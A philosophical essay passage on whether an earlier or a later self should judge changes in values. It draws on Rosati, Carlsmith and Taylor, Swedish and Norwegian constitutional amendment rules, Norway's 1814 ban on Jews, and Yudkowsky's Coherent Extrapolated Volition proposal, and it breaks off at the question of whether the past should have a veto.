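Rosati proposed a repair in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). Internalism is roughly the view, as Sarch (2011), in *Internalism about a person's good*, defines it, that something can make a person's life better in itself only if she is capable of caring about it. Rosati's version has two tiers. Something can be good for a person only if both of these are true:

1. If she were in ideal conditions for judging her own good, and were looking at her actual situation as someone about to step into it, she would want the thing for her actual self.
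2. When she is in ordinary good conditions, she cares about what she would want in those ideal conditions.

*Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) explains that the "ordinary optimal conditions" of the second tier are the ones most people are in most of the time. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion. The ideal conditions are those in which a person's judgement could not go wrong, perhaps because she knew everything relevant and was perfectly rational. Passing both tiers is necessary but not sufficient for something to be good for her.

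Hawkins's example is Miserable Martha, an artist who has regular bouts of serious depression and rightly suspects that they improve her art. A medication would end them. It would also change her personality a little and make her much less creative, but she could have healthy relationships that are impossible for her now, and succeed at other things. Hawkins stipulates that the medicated life is the best one open to Martha, but thinks that when Martha is well, a full and accurate description of that life might not attract her at all.

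Taking the medication can still pass Rosati's test. Martha in ideal conditions would have to want her actual self to take it, and the actual Martha, on a good day, would have to care what she would want in those conditions. She doesn't have to like the idea of the medicated life. She gives process approval by accepting that what she would want in ideal conditions should carry some weight with her, whatever it turns out to be. If someone convinced her that her idealised self would choose the medication, she would have at least some motive to take it.

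If the test also required outcome approval, Martha, as she is now, would have to approve of the medicated life. She doesn't, so she would keep both her art and her depressions and, given Hawkins's stipulation, miss the best life available to her, which is a case of freezing. But suppose instead that the drug would only make her placid, and that the conditions she trusted as ideal were a bad choice. The extra requirement would then protect her from drift. Martha can't tell which case she is in, because the medicated life looks equally unattractive to her in both.

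The two sides in Rosati's test are the actual Martha and an idealised Martha who will never exist, not an earlier self and a later one. The test does not require the approval of the Martha who would spend thirty years on the medication, although the idealised Martha is supposed to know how those years would feel.

In practice, process approval is hard to separate from outcome approval. When Martha hears the recommendation, she may say that she can't trust any standpoint that would have her give up painting. She would then no longer care what it recommends, and the medication would fail the second tier. Sometimes this is reasonable, as with the calculator that showed an absurd rent. But if she may withdraw her trust whenever she dislikes the advice, the two tiers give the earlier self a veto. To avoid this, she needs a reason for distrust other than the advice itself, such as evidence that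 the standpoint leaves out what painting is like.

### Why trust a calm afternoon?

The second tier gives the last word to someone who is awake, sober and calm, but it isn't obvious that this person deserves it. Joe Carlsmith, discussing idealisation generally, asks why anyone should prefer calm judgement to impassioned judgement. Martha might ask why her depressed self has no say when she thinks she learns something from being depressed. If the ordinary standpoint has to be approved from a further one, that one will need approval too. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, never taking a step of reasoning that another ten copies would reject after thinking about that step for a thousand years. He then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years or another level of checking.

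A defender of Rosati can reply that the ordinary conditions don't have to be the best ones for judging. A patient has to be competent to consent to an operation, but she doesn't have to be a surgeon. Similarly, the second tier establishes whether the adviser has any standing with the person, and only the actual person can grant that standing. This stops the regress, but it also means no one can correct the person's views about which advisers to trust. Carlsmith objects to this feature of any theory on which people's actual attitudes determine the ideal conditions, because some people would pick conditions that settled their beliefs early and left them permanently deceived.

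Hawkins raises a different worry with the example of Miserable Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. Maud is neither drunk nor delirious, and she may well consider different conditions ideal than Martha would. But Rosati's ideal conditions must both reveal what is really good for people and command everyone's respect on an ordinary day, and Hawkins argues that no single set of conditions does both. She also doubts that any human being, however informed and rational, would reliably see what was good for her. Sarch goes further and argues that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with the two-tier test.

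These objections are serious for the test as a theory of what is good for people, but less so for the test as a rule about whose judgement may govern someone. If Maud has no respect for the standpoint from which pleasure looks good, other people have a reason not to impose that view on her, even if it is correct. The drawback is that the rule does nothing to change Maud's own view if she is mistaken.

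Hawkins would drop the second tier and change when the response must occur. On her view, something is good for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. A future good doesn't have to attract her beforehand. The medicated Martha has to find some value in her friendships once she has them, but the present Martha's indifference to them doesn't matter. This is a weaker claim than giving the later self the final say, because Hawkins makes a positive response necessary but doesn't claim it is enough, and someone who enjoys her new life might still have had a better one.

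### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch raised a more basic challenge in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If I want to know the time, I should ask someone with a working watch, because her judgement tracks a fact that doesn't depend on her. Someone who believes in independent facts about value can defend consulting a calm and informed judge in the same way. But if a theory like Railton's holds that the idealised self's wishes *make* something good, there is no independent fact for those wishes to track. Enoch asks why they should then count for more than Lonnie's craving for milk.

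Part of the answer is that people want to be able to be wrong. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a philosophy blog post, argues that if my disapproving of something makes it wrong for me, I can never be mistaken and have nothing to learn from reflection. That is a good reason to want a theory that includes idealisation. Enoch can agree and still say that wanting this result doesn't explain why idealisation is the right way to get it.

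A better answer is that information shows people what they want. Telling Alfred that his puppy is a robot serves a wish he already had, and so does telling Lonnie that he is dehydrated. But idealised selves are usually also calm, imaginative or empathetic, and it is harder to show that these qualities serve a person's existing wishes if she is emotionally cold and likes being that way.

Other philosophers appeal to colour. Perhaps a tomato's being red is just its looking red to normal viewers in daylight, and no one thinks that choosing daylight over candlelight presupposes some deeper redness. The comparison shows that a response can count for more under some conditions than others without an independent fact behind it. It helps less with choosing the conditions, because people mostly agree about daylight, while Martha and Maud may disagree about who judges well.

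Rosati's second tier suggests an answer, that the idealised self's wishes count because the person cares about them. Enoch would ask why she cares. Probably she thinks she would be more likely to get things right in those conditions, which assumes there is something to get right. He suspects that people ordinarily assume this when they think about value. If Martha became convinced that the assumption was false, she might lose interest in her idealised self. She might also stay interested, since some people simply want their lives to follow the wishes they have when sober. So Rosati's answer survives, but it makes the idealised self's authority depend on a preference that some people lack and others could lose. Enoch pressed the challenge again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, where he observes that philosophers who explain values by people's responses rarely count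 all of those people's actual responses.

### Values the earlier self has never lived with

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to doubt that an earlier self can assess what she might become. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it, and they tell her that it is wonderful but that she can't understand it until she tries it. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Becoming a vampire would be both, and Paul thinks that becoming a parent often is too. The person can't follow the usual advice, which is to estimate how good each outcome would be for her and choose the option with the highest expected value, because she can't make the estimate. Her friends' reports don't solve the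 problem, because her friends now have the tastes of vampires.

If Paul is right, outcome approval is often little more than a guess, and so is refusal. Rosati's test seems to avoid this problem only in part. Martha doesn't have to assess the medicated life herself, but she has to decide whether to trust someone who has somehow learned what that life is like from the inside, and she has never lived with that person's outlook either.

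Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out what it is like and who they will become. This is close to pure process approval. Nora could agree to her year of reading to discover what it would make of her, without forecasting the result. When it made her an egoist, she would have learned what she wanted to know, but she would not have agreed beforehand that whatever she became would be an improvement.

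The earlier self's ignorance also has limits. Paul allows that nobody has to be eaten by a shark to know it would be bad. Nora may not know what it is like to be an egoist, but she knows that someone else will go without the money she stops giving. Her objection isn't mainly about how an egoist's life feels, so her inexperience doesn't disqualify it.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues against the idea that such changes depend on a single choice made in ignorance. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class to come to care more about classical music. The student may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony, and she knows that her present reasons for listening are worse than the ones she would have if she loved the music. Callard calls her reason for attending *proleptic*, which means that she acts on it while recognising that she doesn't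 yet fully grasp it. As she grasps more of it over the months, she can adjust her efforts. She therefore brings about the change herself, with partial knowledge of what she is aiming for.

In Callard's dilemma about self-creation, the old values seemed either to contain the new ones already or to give no support for them. Her way out is to give the later self a kind of priority. A student's struggles make sense in light of the love of music she is working towards, and she can properly say what she was after only once she has it.

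Callard's account works best where the earlier self hoped for something like the outcome. Nora wasn't trying to become an egoist, and Martha isn't trying to care less about art. If Nora's aim is described more broadly, as wanting to care about the right things, the egoist she became could claim to have achieved it. But if the year had made her more generous instead, she could have made the same claim.

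### Taylor and the reverse transition

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1993), Charles Taylor recommends examining the change from the earlier self to the later one instead of asking which is better placed to judge. He thinks people arguing about morality rarely prove a view from premises everyone accepts. More often they show that moving from one view to another removes an error, for example by exposing a contradiction, clearing up a confusion or taking account of something the person had refused to consider.

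In one of Taylor's examples, a man can't tell whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that love and resentment exclude each other. Once he sees that a person can feel both, he is sure that he loves her. He knows that he now understands himself better because he has cleared up a confusion, and he doesn't need a theory of love to know this. Similarly, someone who sees something incredible, rubs his eyes and looks again has reason to trust the second look. The man could return to his earlier view only by falling into the same confusion again.

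Suppose Nora realised from the novel that she had been mistaking guilt about her parents' money for concern about the poor. In January, Nora could have recognised this if a friend had pointed it out, so that part of the change passes Taylor's test. But recognising the guilt doesn't settle whether she should stop giving or give for a better reason, so becoming an egoist was a further step.

We can test that step by imagining it in reverse. Nora, now an egoist, reads a nurse's memoir of a famine and starts giving again. She says that as an egoist she ignored other people's suffering. When she first became an egoist, she had said that as an altruist she ignored her own life. If both oversights were real, each conversion corrected something, and the test doesn't show which direction is better. If only one was real, the test favours the conversion that corrected it, without assuming that the later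 view is better because it came later.

This also partly answers the charge of Whiggishness. When a society's opinions drift at random, there is no more reason to favor a change than its reversal. But if a historian can identify a confusion that people got rid of and could return to only by forgetting something, that is better evidence of progress than the fact that society gradually came to resemble the present.

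Taylor's test also has gaps. Martha would gain friendships by starting the medication and regain her art by stopping it. Neither change corrects a mistake, so the test can't rank the two lives, even though Hawkins has stipulated that one is better. Some improvements come from acquiring an ability rather than correcting an error. The test also relies on an error that both sides *could* recognise, and a stubborn earlier self may refuse to recognise any. Someone then has to specify the conditions under which she would, which brings back a milder version of Rosati's problem. It is milder because people can often agree that they were confused about one particular thing even when they could never agree on a description of the ideal judge.

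### Galaxy Joe

Taylor's test is no use if the earlier self can't follow the explanation. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) contains an extreme case. He points out that philosophers talk about a fully informed self as if she were an ordinary person who had read more, when she would have to be something like a god. So he imagines a version of himself with an optimally designed brain the size of a galaxy, and calls him galaxy Joe.

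Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world, which is full of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and also mentions abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he is drawn to the puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that choosing them would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity". By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe.

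On the view Carlsmith is examining, no independent facts about value determine which self is right. He considers three other ways to pick out the idealised self whose verdict counts, and finds problems with all of them. One is full information, which doesn't seem to be enough by itself. If Carlsmith can't now learn from facts about the world what to want for its own sake, his idealised self, "galaxy Joe", won't learn it from more of them. Different routes to full information may also produce galaxy Joes who disagree.

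Carlsmith could appeal instead to his present attitudes about how to idealise himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI guided by people's idealised wishes does this when it refers to the people they wish they were. But those attitudes conflict with one another, and it isn't clear why a wish about his wishes should outrank the wishes themselves. The third candidate is the set of attitudes he would have after idealisation, but these are too easy to satisfy. Someone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also get him to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

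Rosati's two-tier test combines the second and third candidates, since the actual person approves of the standpoint and the idealised self approves of the result. Carlsmith considers such mixtures in general and asks which one to use, and why. The test rules out the paperclip case if Carlsmith, on an ordinary day, has no respect for brainwashed judgement. It doesn't help with galaxy Joe, because Carlsmith has some respect for full information but can't tell how much he should have.

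Carlsmith concludes that he has to choose how much authority to give his idealised selves. They are "candidate advisors", and none of them has authority already. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self and whatever in him would produce it. He thinks that even if every reasonable way of idealising a person led to the same place, that would be one more fact for the person to respond to. He compares his position to existentialism, because some of these choices create a standard rather than try to match one. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can be more than arbitrary.

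He is also willing to defer in some cases. He often imagines a ghostly version of himself who isn't much cleverer than he is, but who can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect people. He trusts this ghost a good deal. If the ghost makes copies of itself, alters its own mind and founds a civilisation, he is strongly inclined to follow it at first, but he becomes less confident as the ghosts become harder to understand.

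One of Carlsmith's readers proposed small steps, in which each slightly improved self approves the next. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable version, and that such a self could be worth deferring to, even about how to continue. But small steps can also take Nora somewhere she would have rejected in January. Another reader argued that people with firm convictions could lose something real by handing them over to a process of reflection they barely understand. Carlsmith found this plausible and added that caution about idealisation might be reasonable for almost everyone. A third objected that nobody picks her advisers from a neutral position, since earlier influences have already shaped her. Carlsmith answered that he hadn't meant the ghosts to solve the problem of diverging selves. His point was that taking responsibility for the choice is different from looking for a self who has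 already settled it.

This is sensible advice for Carlsmith when he is deciding about the puppies, because only one version of him is making the decision. In Nora's case, both her earlier and later selves could follow it. In January, the altruist can decide that the egoist she would become has no authority over her, and choose not to read the novel. If she does read it, the egoist can decide in December that the altruist has no authority over her.

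## Constitutions that need approval before and after an election

In January, Nora can't ask her December self what she thinks of egoism, but a country can do something a little like that when it changes its constitution. In Sweden, one parliament approves the change, voters elect another, and the new parliament has to approve it again. Norway has a related rule. Because the change needs support from both the people now in office and their successors, it looks like two-sided endorsement for a whole society.

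### Two votes in Sweden

*The Instrument of Government* (2024), the main part of Sweden's constitution, requires the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, to approve a constitutional change twice in identical words, with a general election between the two decisions (Chapter 8, Article 14). The first decision leaves the proposal pending, and the new Riksdag may only adopt or reject it as written, according to a Riksdag (2026) list of pending proposals. The proposal must first reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, unless five-sixths of the Committee on the Constitution agree to an exception. Both decisions have so far needed only a simple majority of those voting.

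Voters can also block a proposal directly. Under Article 16, a tenth of the Riksdag's members can request a referendum, and if a third support the request, the referendum takes place on election day. The proposal fails only if most people voting in the referendum reject it and the "no" votes exceed half the valid votes in the election. If six million people cast valid votes for the Riksdag, more than three million have to vote "no" to block the proposal. A "yes" majority doesn't adopt the proposal, since the new Riksdag still has to vote on it.

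The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* states that the two-vote requirement is meant to allow time for reflection, but that time can be short. The Riksdag first approved a constitutional right to abortion on 20 May 2026 and approved it again on 11 November, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). The votes could be less than six months apart because the required nine months run from the proposal's arrival in the chamber to election day. The same proposal allowed the state to revoke some dual nationals' citizenship and to restrict criminal associations, and members who wanted only the abortion right could not rewrite the proposal.

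A week earlier, the Riksdag had made future amendments harder. From 1 April 2027, at least half of all members must support the first decision and at least two-thirds the second, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). With 349 seats, that means 175 votes and then 233. The first decision must normally come at least four months before the election, a deadline the abortion proposal would have missed by a week. Teige (2026), in *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards*, gives the final vote on the stricter rule as 284 to 61, which met the new two-thirds requirement even though a simple majority would have been enough.

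All 61 votes against came from the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party. According to Fria Tider's *SD kräver folkomröstning om grundlagsändringen*, an article on a partisan news site, the party argued that the new threshold gives the Social Democrats a veto whatever an elected majority wants. This is slightly overstated, because blocking an amendment takes 117 members and the Social Democrats, who cast 99 votes that day, would need allies. They also told the Riksdag that two-thirds support was already the practice. But the general complaint is fair, because 117 members will be able to block a change that the other 232 want. The decision of the people who wrote the existing text would then prevail, though they may have died long ago.

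### Norway's ban on Jews

In Norway, members of the Storting, the parliament, must propose a constitutional amendment in the first three years of a four-year term. The next Storting votes on it in the first three years of its own. To pass, an amendment needs a two-thirds majority with at least two-thirds of the 169 members present, according to the Storting's *Consideration of proposed amendments to the Constitution*. The rule is now Article 121 of the constitution. Unlike in Sweden, the earlier parliament doesn't vote on the proposal, so it has no veto. It only gives notice of the proposal, so that voters can consider it when they choose the next Storting.

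An early version of this rule determined how long Norway's ban on Jews would last. *The Jewish minority in Norway*, published by the Norwegian government, confirms that the constitution of 1814 banned Jews from entering the country. The ban was in Article 2, which also required Lutherans to raise their children as Lutherans. Under Article 112, one ordinary Storting had to receive and publish a proposed amendment, and the next could adopt it by a two-thirds majority. Ordinary Stortings met every three years.

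In 1839 the poet Henrik Wergeland, whose father had helped to write the ban, drafted a proposal to repeal it, and a member presented it for him. In *Forslag til Ophævelsen af Grundlovens § 2, sidste Passus*, Wergeland appealed to a feeling higher than reverence for an earlier assembly's decisions. He rejected the idea that every point of the constitution was untouchable, "the bad with the good".

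The Storting voted on repeal on 9 September 1842. Hans Holmboe, in *Ethvert Menneske er vor Næste*, remarked during the debate that every speaker so far had supported repeal, but that he still feared the result. The vote was 51 to 43 in favour, twelve short of the 63 needed for a two-thirds majority. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, repeal won simple majorities again in 1845 and 1848 but fell short of two-thirds both times. It passed by 93 to 10 on 13 June 1851, six years after Wergeland's death.

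Twelve years passed between the proposal and its adoption. We can see which requirement caused the delay by removing the requirements one at a time and assuming that members would have voted as they did.

| Requirements | Earliest repeal |
|---|---|
| Intervening election and two-thirds majority | 1851, as happened |
| Intervening election and simple majority | 1842 |
| Two-thirds majority in a single vote | 1851, unless two-thirds already supported repeal in 1839 |
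| Simple majority in a single vote | 1839, if a majority existed then |

The two-thirds requirement delayed repeal for the nine years after 1842. The requirement to wait for an election delayed it by at most the three years before that, and probably not at all, since repeal won only 54% of the Storting's votes in 1842 and is unlikely to have won two-thirds in 1839.

A defender of the two-thirds requirement can say that the wait made the repeal more secure. If a simple majority had been enough to repeal the ban in 1842, five members could have restored it by changing sides. In *En Plet paa Frihedens blanke Skjold*, Jens Lauritz Arup warned that admitting Jews would achieve very little while public opinion was against them, although he thought the constitution's ban was a separate question. By 1851 nine in ten members supported repeal, so a small shift could not have undone it. But the delay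 harmed Jews who wanted to live in Norway, and they had no vote in any of these elections.

Article 112 also had a more troublesome requirement, which allowed amendments only where experience showed a need for them and only if they left the spirit of the constitution intact. Peder Fauchald, in *Jødeparagrafen, og Grundlovens Aand*, told the Storting in 1842 that the ban conflicted with natural human rights but had grown out of one of the constitution's founding principles. He also doubted whether anyone could yet have the necessary experience. This doubt is somewhat absurd, because a country that keeps Jews out will get little experience of letting them in. The Supreme Court had advised, by seven votes to two, that repeal would not affect the constitution's spirit. If it had advised the opposite and the Storting had agreed, even a majority of 93 to 10 could not have repealed the ban.

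The next bans removed from Article 2 applied to Catholics. The Storting lifted the ban on monastic orders in 1897 but kept the one on Jesuits until 1956. In 1925 an overwhelming majority rejected another attempt to admit the Jesuits. The amendment rule didn't cause that defeat, since most members wanted the ban.

### Principles that no majority may change

Two-thirds of each legislative chamber can amend most of Germany's Basic Law of 1949, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their participation in making laws, or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20. Those principles include human dignity, democracy and the rule that the law binds the government. The drafters remembered March 1933, when more than two-thirds of the deputies voting in the Reichstag gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament's consent.

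Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law puts human dignity beyond amendment. This gives the earlier self a veto with no end date, but the later self keeps some control because later judges decide what dignity requires. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that let the state tap people's telephones without telling them and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appoints. Three of the eight judges thought the amendment violated Article 79(3).

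The United States used the same device to protect the slave trade. Until 1808, Article V of its constitution ruled out any amendment affecting the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves, even one that every state wanted. Congress passed a ban in 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day it could. In the few years before the ban took effect, traders brought in tens of thousands of enslaved people.

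In 1861, with southern states already leaving the Union, Congress tried to protect slavery permanently. The Corwin Amendment would have forbidden any later amendment empowering Congress to abolish or interfere with slavery within a state. The House passed it by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12. Only a few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. The Corwin Amendment did not expressly forbid its own repeal, so a later generation might have repealed it first and then abolished slavery, though southern states would have had reason to call that cheating.

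The German clause and the Corwin Amendment were both written to stop later majorities from changing something their drafters valued. Permanence and resistance to majorities are not enough reason to admire the German clause, because the Corwin Amendment would have had both.

A better defence of part of Article 79(3) is that democracy lets successors challenge their predecessors' decisions, so protecting it also protects their ability to change other things. Slavery takes that ability away from the enslaved. This reasoning resembles the option-preserving constraint, but it doesn't justify the clause's protection of the German states, since successors could challenge earlier decisions without them.

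### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. He wrote to James Madison from Paris on 6 September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", which means that people may use it while they live but can't dispose of it after they die. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he calculated that half of the people over 21 alive on a given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that a constitution, a law or a public debt should expire after 19 years, because most of the adults who agreed to it would be dead by then.

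Jefferson argued that an expiry date is better than a power of repeal, because factions, bribery and unrepresentative assemblies can prevent a majority from repealing what it dislikes. In Norway in 1842, for example, 51 members wanted to repeal the ban, but 43 were enough to keep it. If the ban had had an expiry date, the 43 would have needed a majority to renew it.

But Jefferson's schedule might not have helped the Jews much. The Norwegian constitution would have lapsed in 1833, six years before Wergeland proposed lifting the ban. If the Storting had renewed the ban in 1833 and waited for the next expiry to reconsider it, the question would have come up again in 1852, a year after the actual repeal.

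Madison replied on 4 February 1790. He doubted that a government could keep people's respect if they had to start it again so often, and he feared a gap in which no government had authority. He also expected property to lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry. Finally, he pointed out that some debts benefit those who inherit them. If one generation borrows to defend its country's independence, the next generation benefits too, so it seems fair for the next generation to repay part of the debt.

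Madison's deepest objection concerned consent. Young people come of age every day without having agreed to the existing laws. Jefferson wanted the living majority to decide, but the young have not agreed to majority rule either. If a law binds only those who expressly accept it, a single newcomer could refuse to be outvoted. Madison concluded that people must count as tacitly accepting established laws when they don't object to them. Tacit consent works reasonably well for the rules of the road, but badly for a ban that keeps the people who would object out of the country, or for an amendment rule that gives a dissenting majority no way to act on its objection.

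### Binding other people

Political theorists often compare a constitution to the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast. Jon Elster did much to popularise the comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but he expressed doubts about it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Odysseus had himself tied up, whereas the people who write a constitution are often trying to bind their rivals or successors. Elster cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Norway's constitutional assembly of 1814 gives Seip some support, since its ban on Jews entering the country took nothing away from its members, who were already there.

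Elster also observes that a society has no one outside it to enforce the limits it sets on itself. In 1942, under German occupation, Vidkun Quisling's government restored the ban on Jews without going through two Stortings, as the constitution required for amendments. The ban lasted until 1945.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises a different objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Odysseus knows the sirens' song will cloud his judgement, but people on both sides of a disagreement about rights are usually thinking clearly. Waldron imagines Bridget, who settles on one religious view after wavering between them. She gives a friend the key to her library so that she can't read the books that might unsettle her, and tells him never to give it back. Later her doubts return and she asks for the key. If the friend refuses, he sides with the earlier Bridget in an argument she is still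 having with herself.

Waldron is mainly arguing against bills of rights that judges can enforce against elected legislatures, but his argument also applies differently to the two parts of the Norwegian rule. The intervening election gives a panicking parliament time to calm down without favouring either side of a lasting disagreement. The two-thirds requirement gives more weight to the votes of those who agree with the old constitution, even after people have had years to think.

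Panic and disagreement can look alike to the people involved. Supporters of Germany's Article 79(3) will say that a majority ready to abandon human dignity is panicking. Waldron can reply that people often say this about majorities they have lost to. Both are right about some cases, but the clause has to be in place before anyone knows which kind of majority it will restrain.

### Voting before the change

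Approval by two parliaments is not equivalent to approval by an earlier and a later self. In Sweden both votes come before the new rule takes effect, and in Norway both the notice and the vote do. The election may bring in different people, or the same people with more information, but nobody has yet lived under the rule. Suppose Nora agrees in January to read the novel, thinks it over for a month, and agrees again in February before opening it. Her care may have prevented a rash decision, but she gave both approvals before the novel could make her an egoist.

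In the Norwegian case, someone in that position would be a woman in 1870 who had grown up after repeal and could not understand why anyone had wanted the ban. The Storting did not have to consult her generation for repeal to stand. A constitution could require a third vote, perhaps ten years after a change took effect, or let the change lapse unless people renewed it. Some writers have proposed commitments with an expiry date for humanity as a whole. The United States came close to testing a change this way with national prohibition, which it adopted in 1919 and repealed in 1933, after living with it for more than a decade.

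A later vote would supply the missing approval, but it would have the same problem as asking the later Nora. People who live under a rule learn what it does, but they may also come to accept it. White voters in a slave state had plenty of experience of slavery, and many would have voted to renew it.

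## Coherent extrapolated volition and the Last Judge

A country can't learn what its successors think of a change until they have lived with it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI could predict their opinion instead. He was asking what people should have an AI do once it is far more capable than they are. If they write their own moral principles into it, any mistake in those principles may last forever. So he suggested that the AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together, and then act on the answer. This differs from the long reflection, another proposal, because the AI would only model people who had done the thinking, rather than leaving real people to do it.

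### What Fred would want

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is for box B, and that anyone who hands him box A hasn't helped him. So far this is like Alfred and his robot puppy, because Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside.

In Yudkowsky's next, harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. The AI can see all this in Fred's mind. It can also predict that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen over the years, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

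Fred's present wishes partly determine the result. Yudkowsky wants volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so people's own wishes determine which of their desires the AI carries forward. The AI determines whether Fred wants his hatred to count before working out what the resulting Fred would want. It can start with what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more facts, since it doesn't yet know which possible Fred is wiser and so can't start with the wiser Fred's definition. It can then put the same question to the Fred who fits that description and keep repeating the process, moving further from the present Fred each time.

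This gives the earlier self some authority over the process and the later self authority over the result, much as Rosati's condition does. But unlike Nora, Fred never gives process approval, because nobody asks him. The AI infers from his mind how he would want to be extrapolated, and he might sincerely object if he heard the inference.

The AI also has to combine the wishes of billions of people. Yudkowsky doesn't want a simple majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%. When the AI can't predict what people would decide, either because the answer depends on chance or because they haven't yet made up their minds about what kind of people to be, it should leave the options open and wait for them to decide. This rule is weaker than an option-preserving constraint, because it applies only where the prediction fails.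 If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict at all, the AI should stop safely and visibly instead of guessing.

### Distance, and the difference between "stop" and "do this"

Yudkowsky uses *distance* mainly to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, they would need a long course of education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible, as with galaxy Joe's preference for light bouncing between mirrors over happy puppies.

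Nora's egoism is at medium distance, because it seemed obvious to her only after a year of reading. But it would seem just as obvious if the novel had corrupted her, so we can't tell from the distance whether the reading educated her.

Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate one another's volitions only over short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. People are bad at extrapolating one another and too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a sufficiently capable AI. He would see little moral difference between a bullet and a genie that warned Fred his wish would kill him, then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing.

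He does limit the power of distant selves, who should find it much easier to stop something than to get something done. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. This may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. An AI should listen when such selves warn that we will regret something, but require far more predictability and agreement before it acts on their positive instructions.

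This is because forbidding something usually leaves more of the future open. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Ruling out one leaves 99, while choosing one eliminates the other 99. One bit is the influence needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so ruling out one future takes about 0.015 bits and choosing one takes about 6.6. But if there are only two equally likely futures, ruling out one is the same as choosing the other, and each takes one bit. Carlsmith's choice between the puppies and the mirrors also has only two options, so galaxy Joe can get the mirrors just by vetoing the puppies.

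The asymmetry also protects present people less than the cheesecake example suggests. People would give up little by leaving cheesecakes alone. But Yudkowsky also wants the AI to discover ordinary practices that later people will regard as crimes, and he suggests that these might include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A "stop" that banned schools would change nearly everyone's life, and it might come from selves whose reasons no living parent could understand.

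### Why he took these rules out

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules on coherence and influence. He had been describing at once a pleasant world to live in and the AI's starting design, which is meant to find out what people want and then, if they prefer, replace itself with something else. He decided that the rules belonged to the pleasant world and should be in the starting design only if they didn't make better rules too hard to reach.

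Suppose the starting design requires 90% agreement for any positive step, and 80% of extrapolated humanity would rather require only 70%. Lowering the threshold is itself a positive step, so it needs 90% and fails. The two-thirds rules in Norway and Sweden create the same problem. Yudkowsky also sees it in a rule that makes people compromise, because the rule applies to any attempt to abolish it. He would allow a complete rewrite of the starting design after a sufficiently strong win.

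This reduces freezing but removes a safeguard against drift. A strong enough majority of extrapolated selves could abolish the higher standard that distant selves must meet to say "do this", so present people could no longer rely on it. Yudkowsky hadn't quite given up the rule, though. In answers to readers at the end of the paper, he says he wouldn't object to a design that looked for agreement among people's medium-distance wishes, as long as these didn't conflict with vetoes from further away.

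He applies similar reasoning to a bill of rights. He would not write one into the starting design, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. But he guesses that extrapolated humanity might write one into the successor design and bind everyone to it forever, even if people later changed their minds. That would be lock-in, much like Germany's Article 79(3), except that extrapolated humanity would be wiser than any real assembly. Its successors might be wiser still, so it isn't clear why extrapolated humanity should have a power that he thinks no programmer should have.

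### Should the past have a veto?

Programmers who build such an AI might want to see what it plans to do before they let it start. Yudkowsky asks, "But should the past have a veto over the future?"

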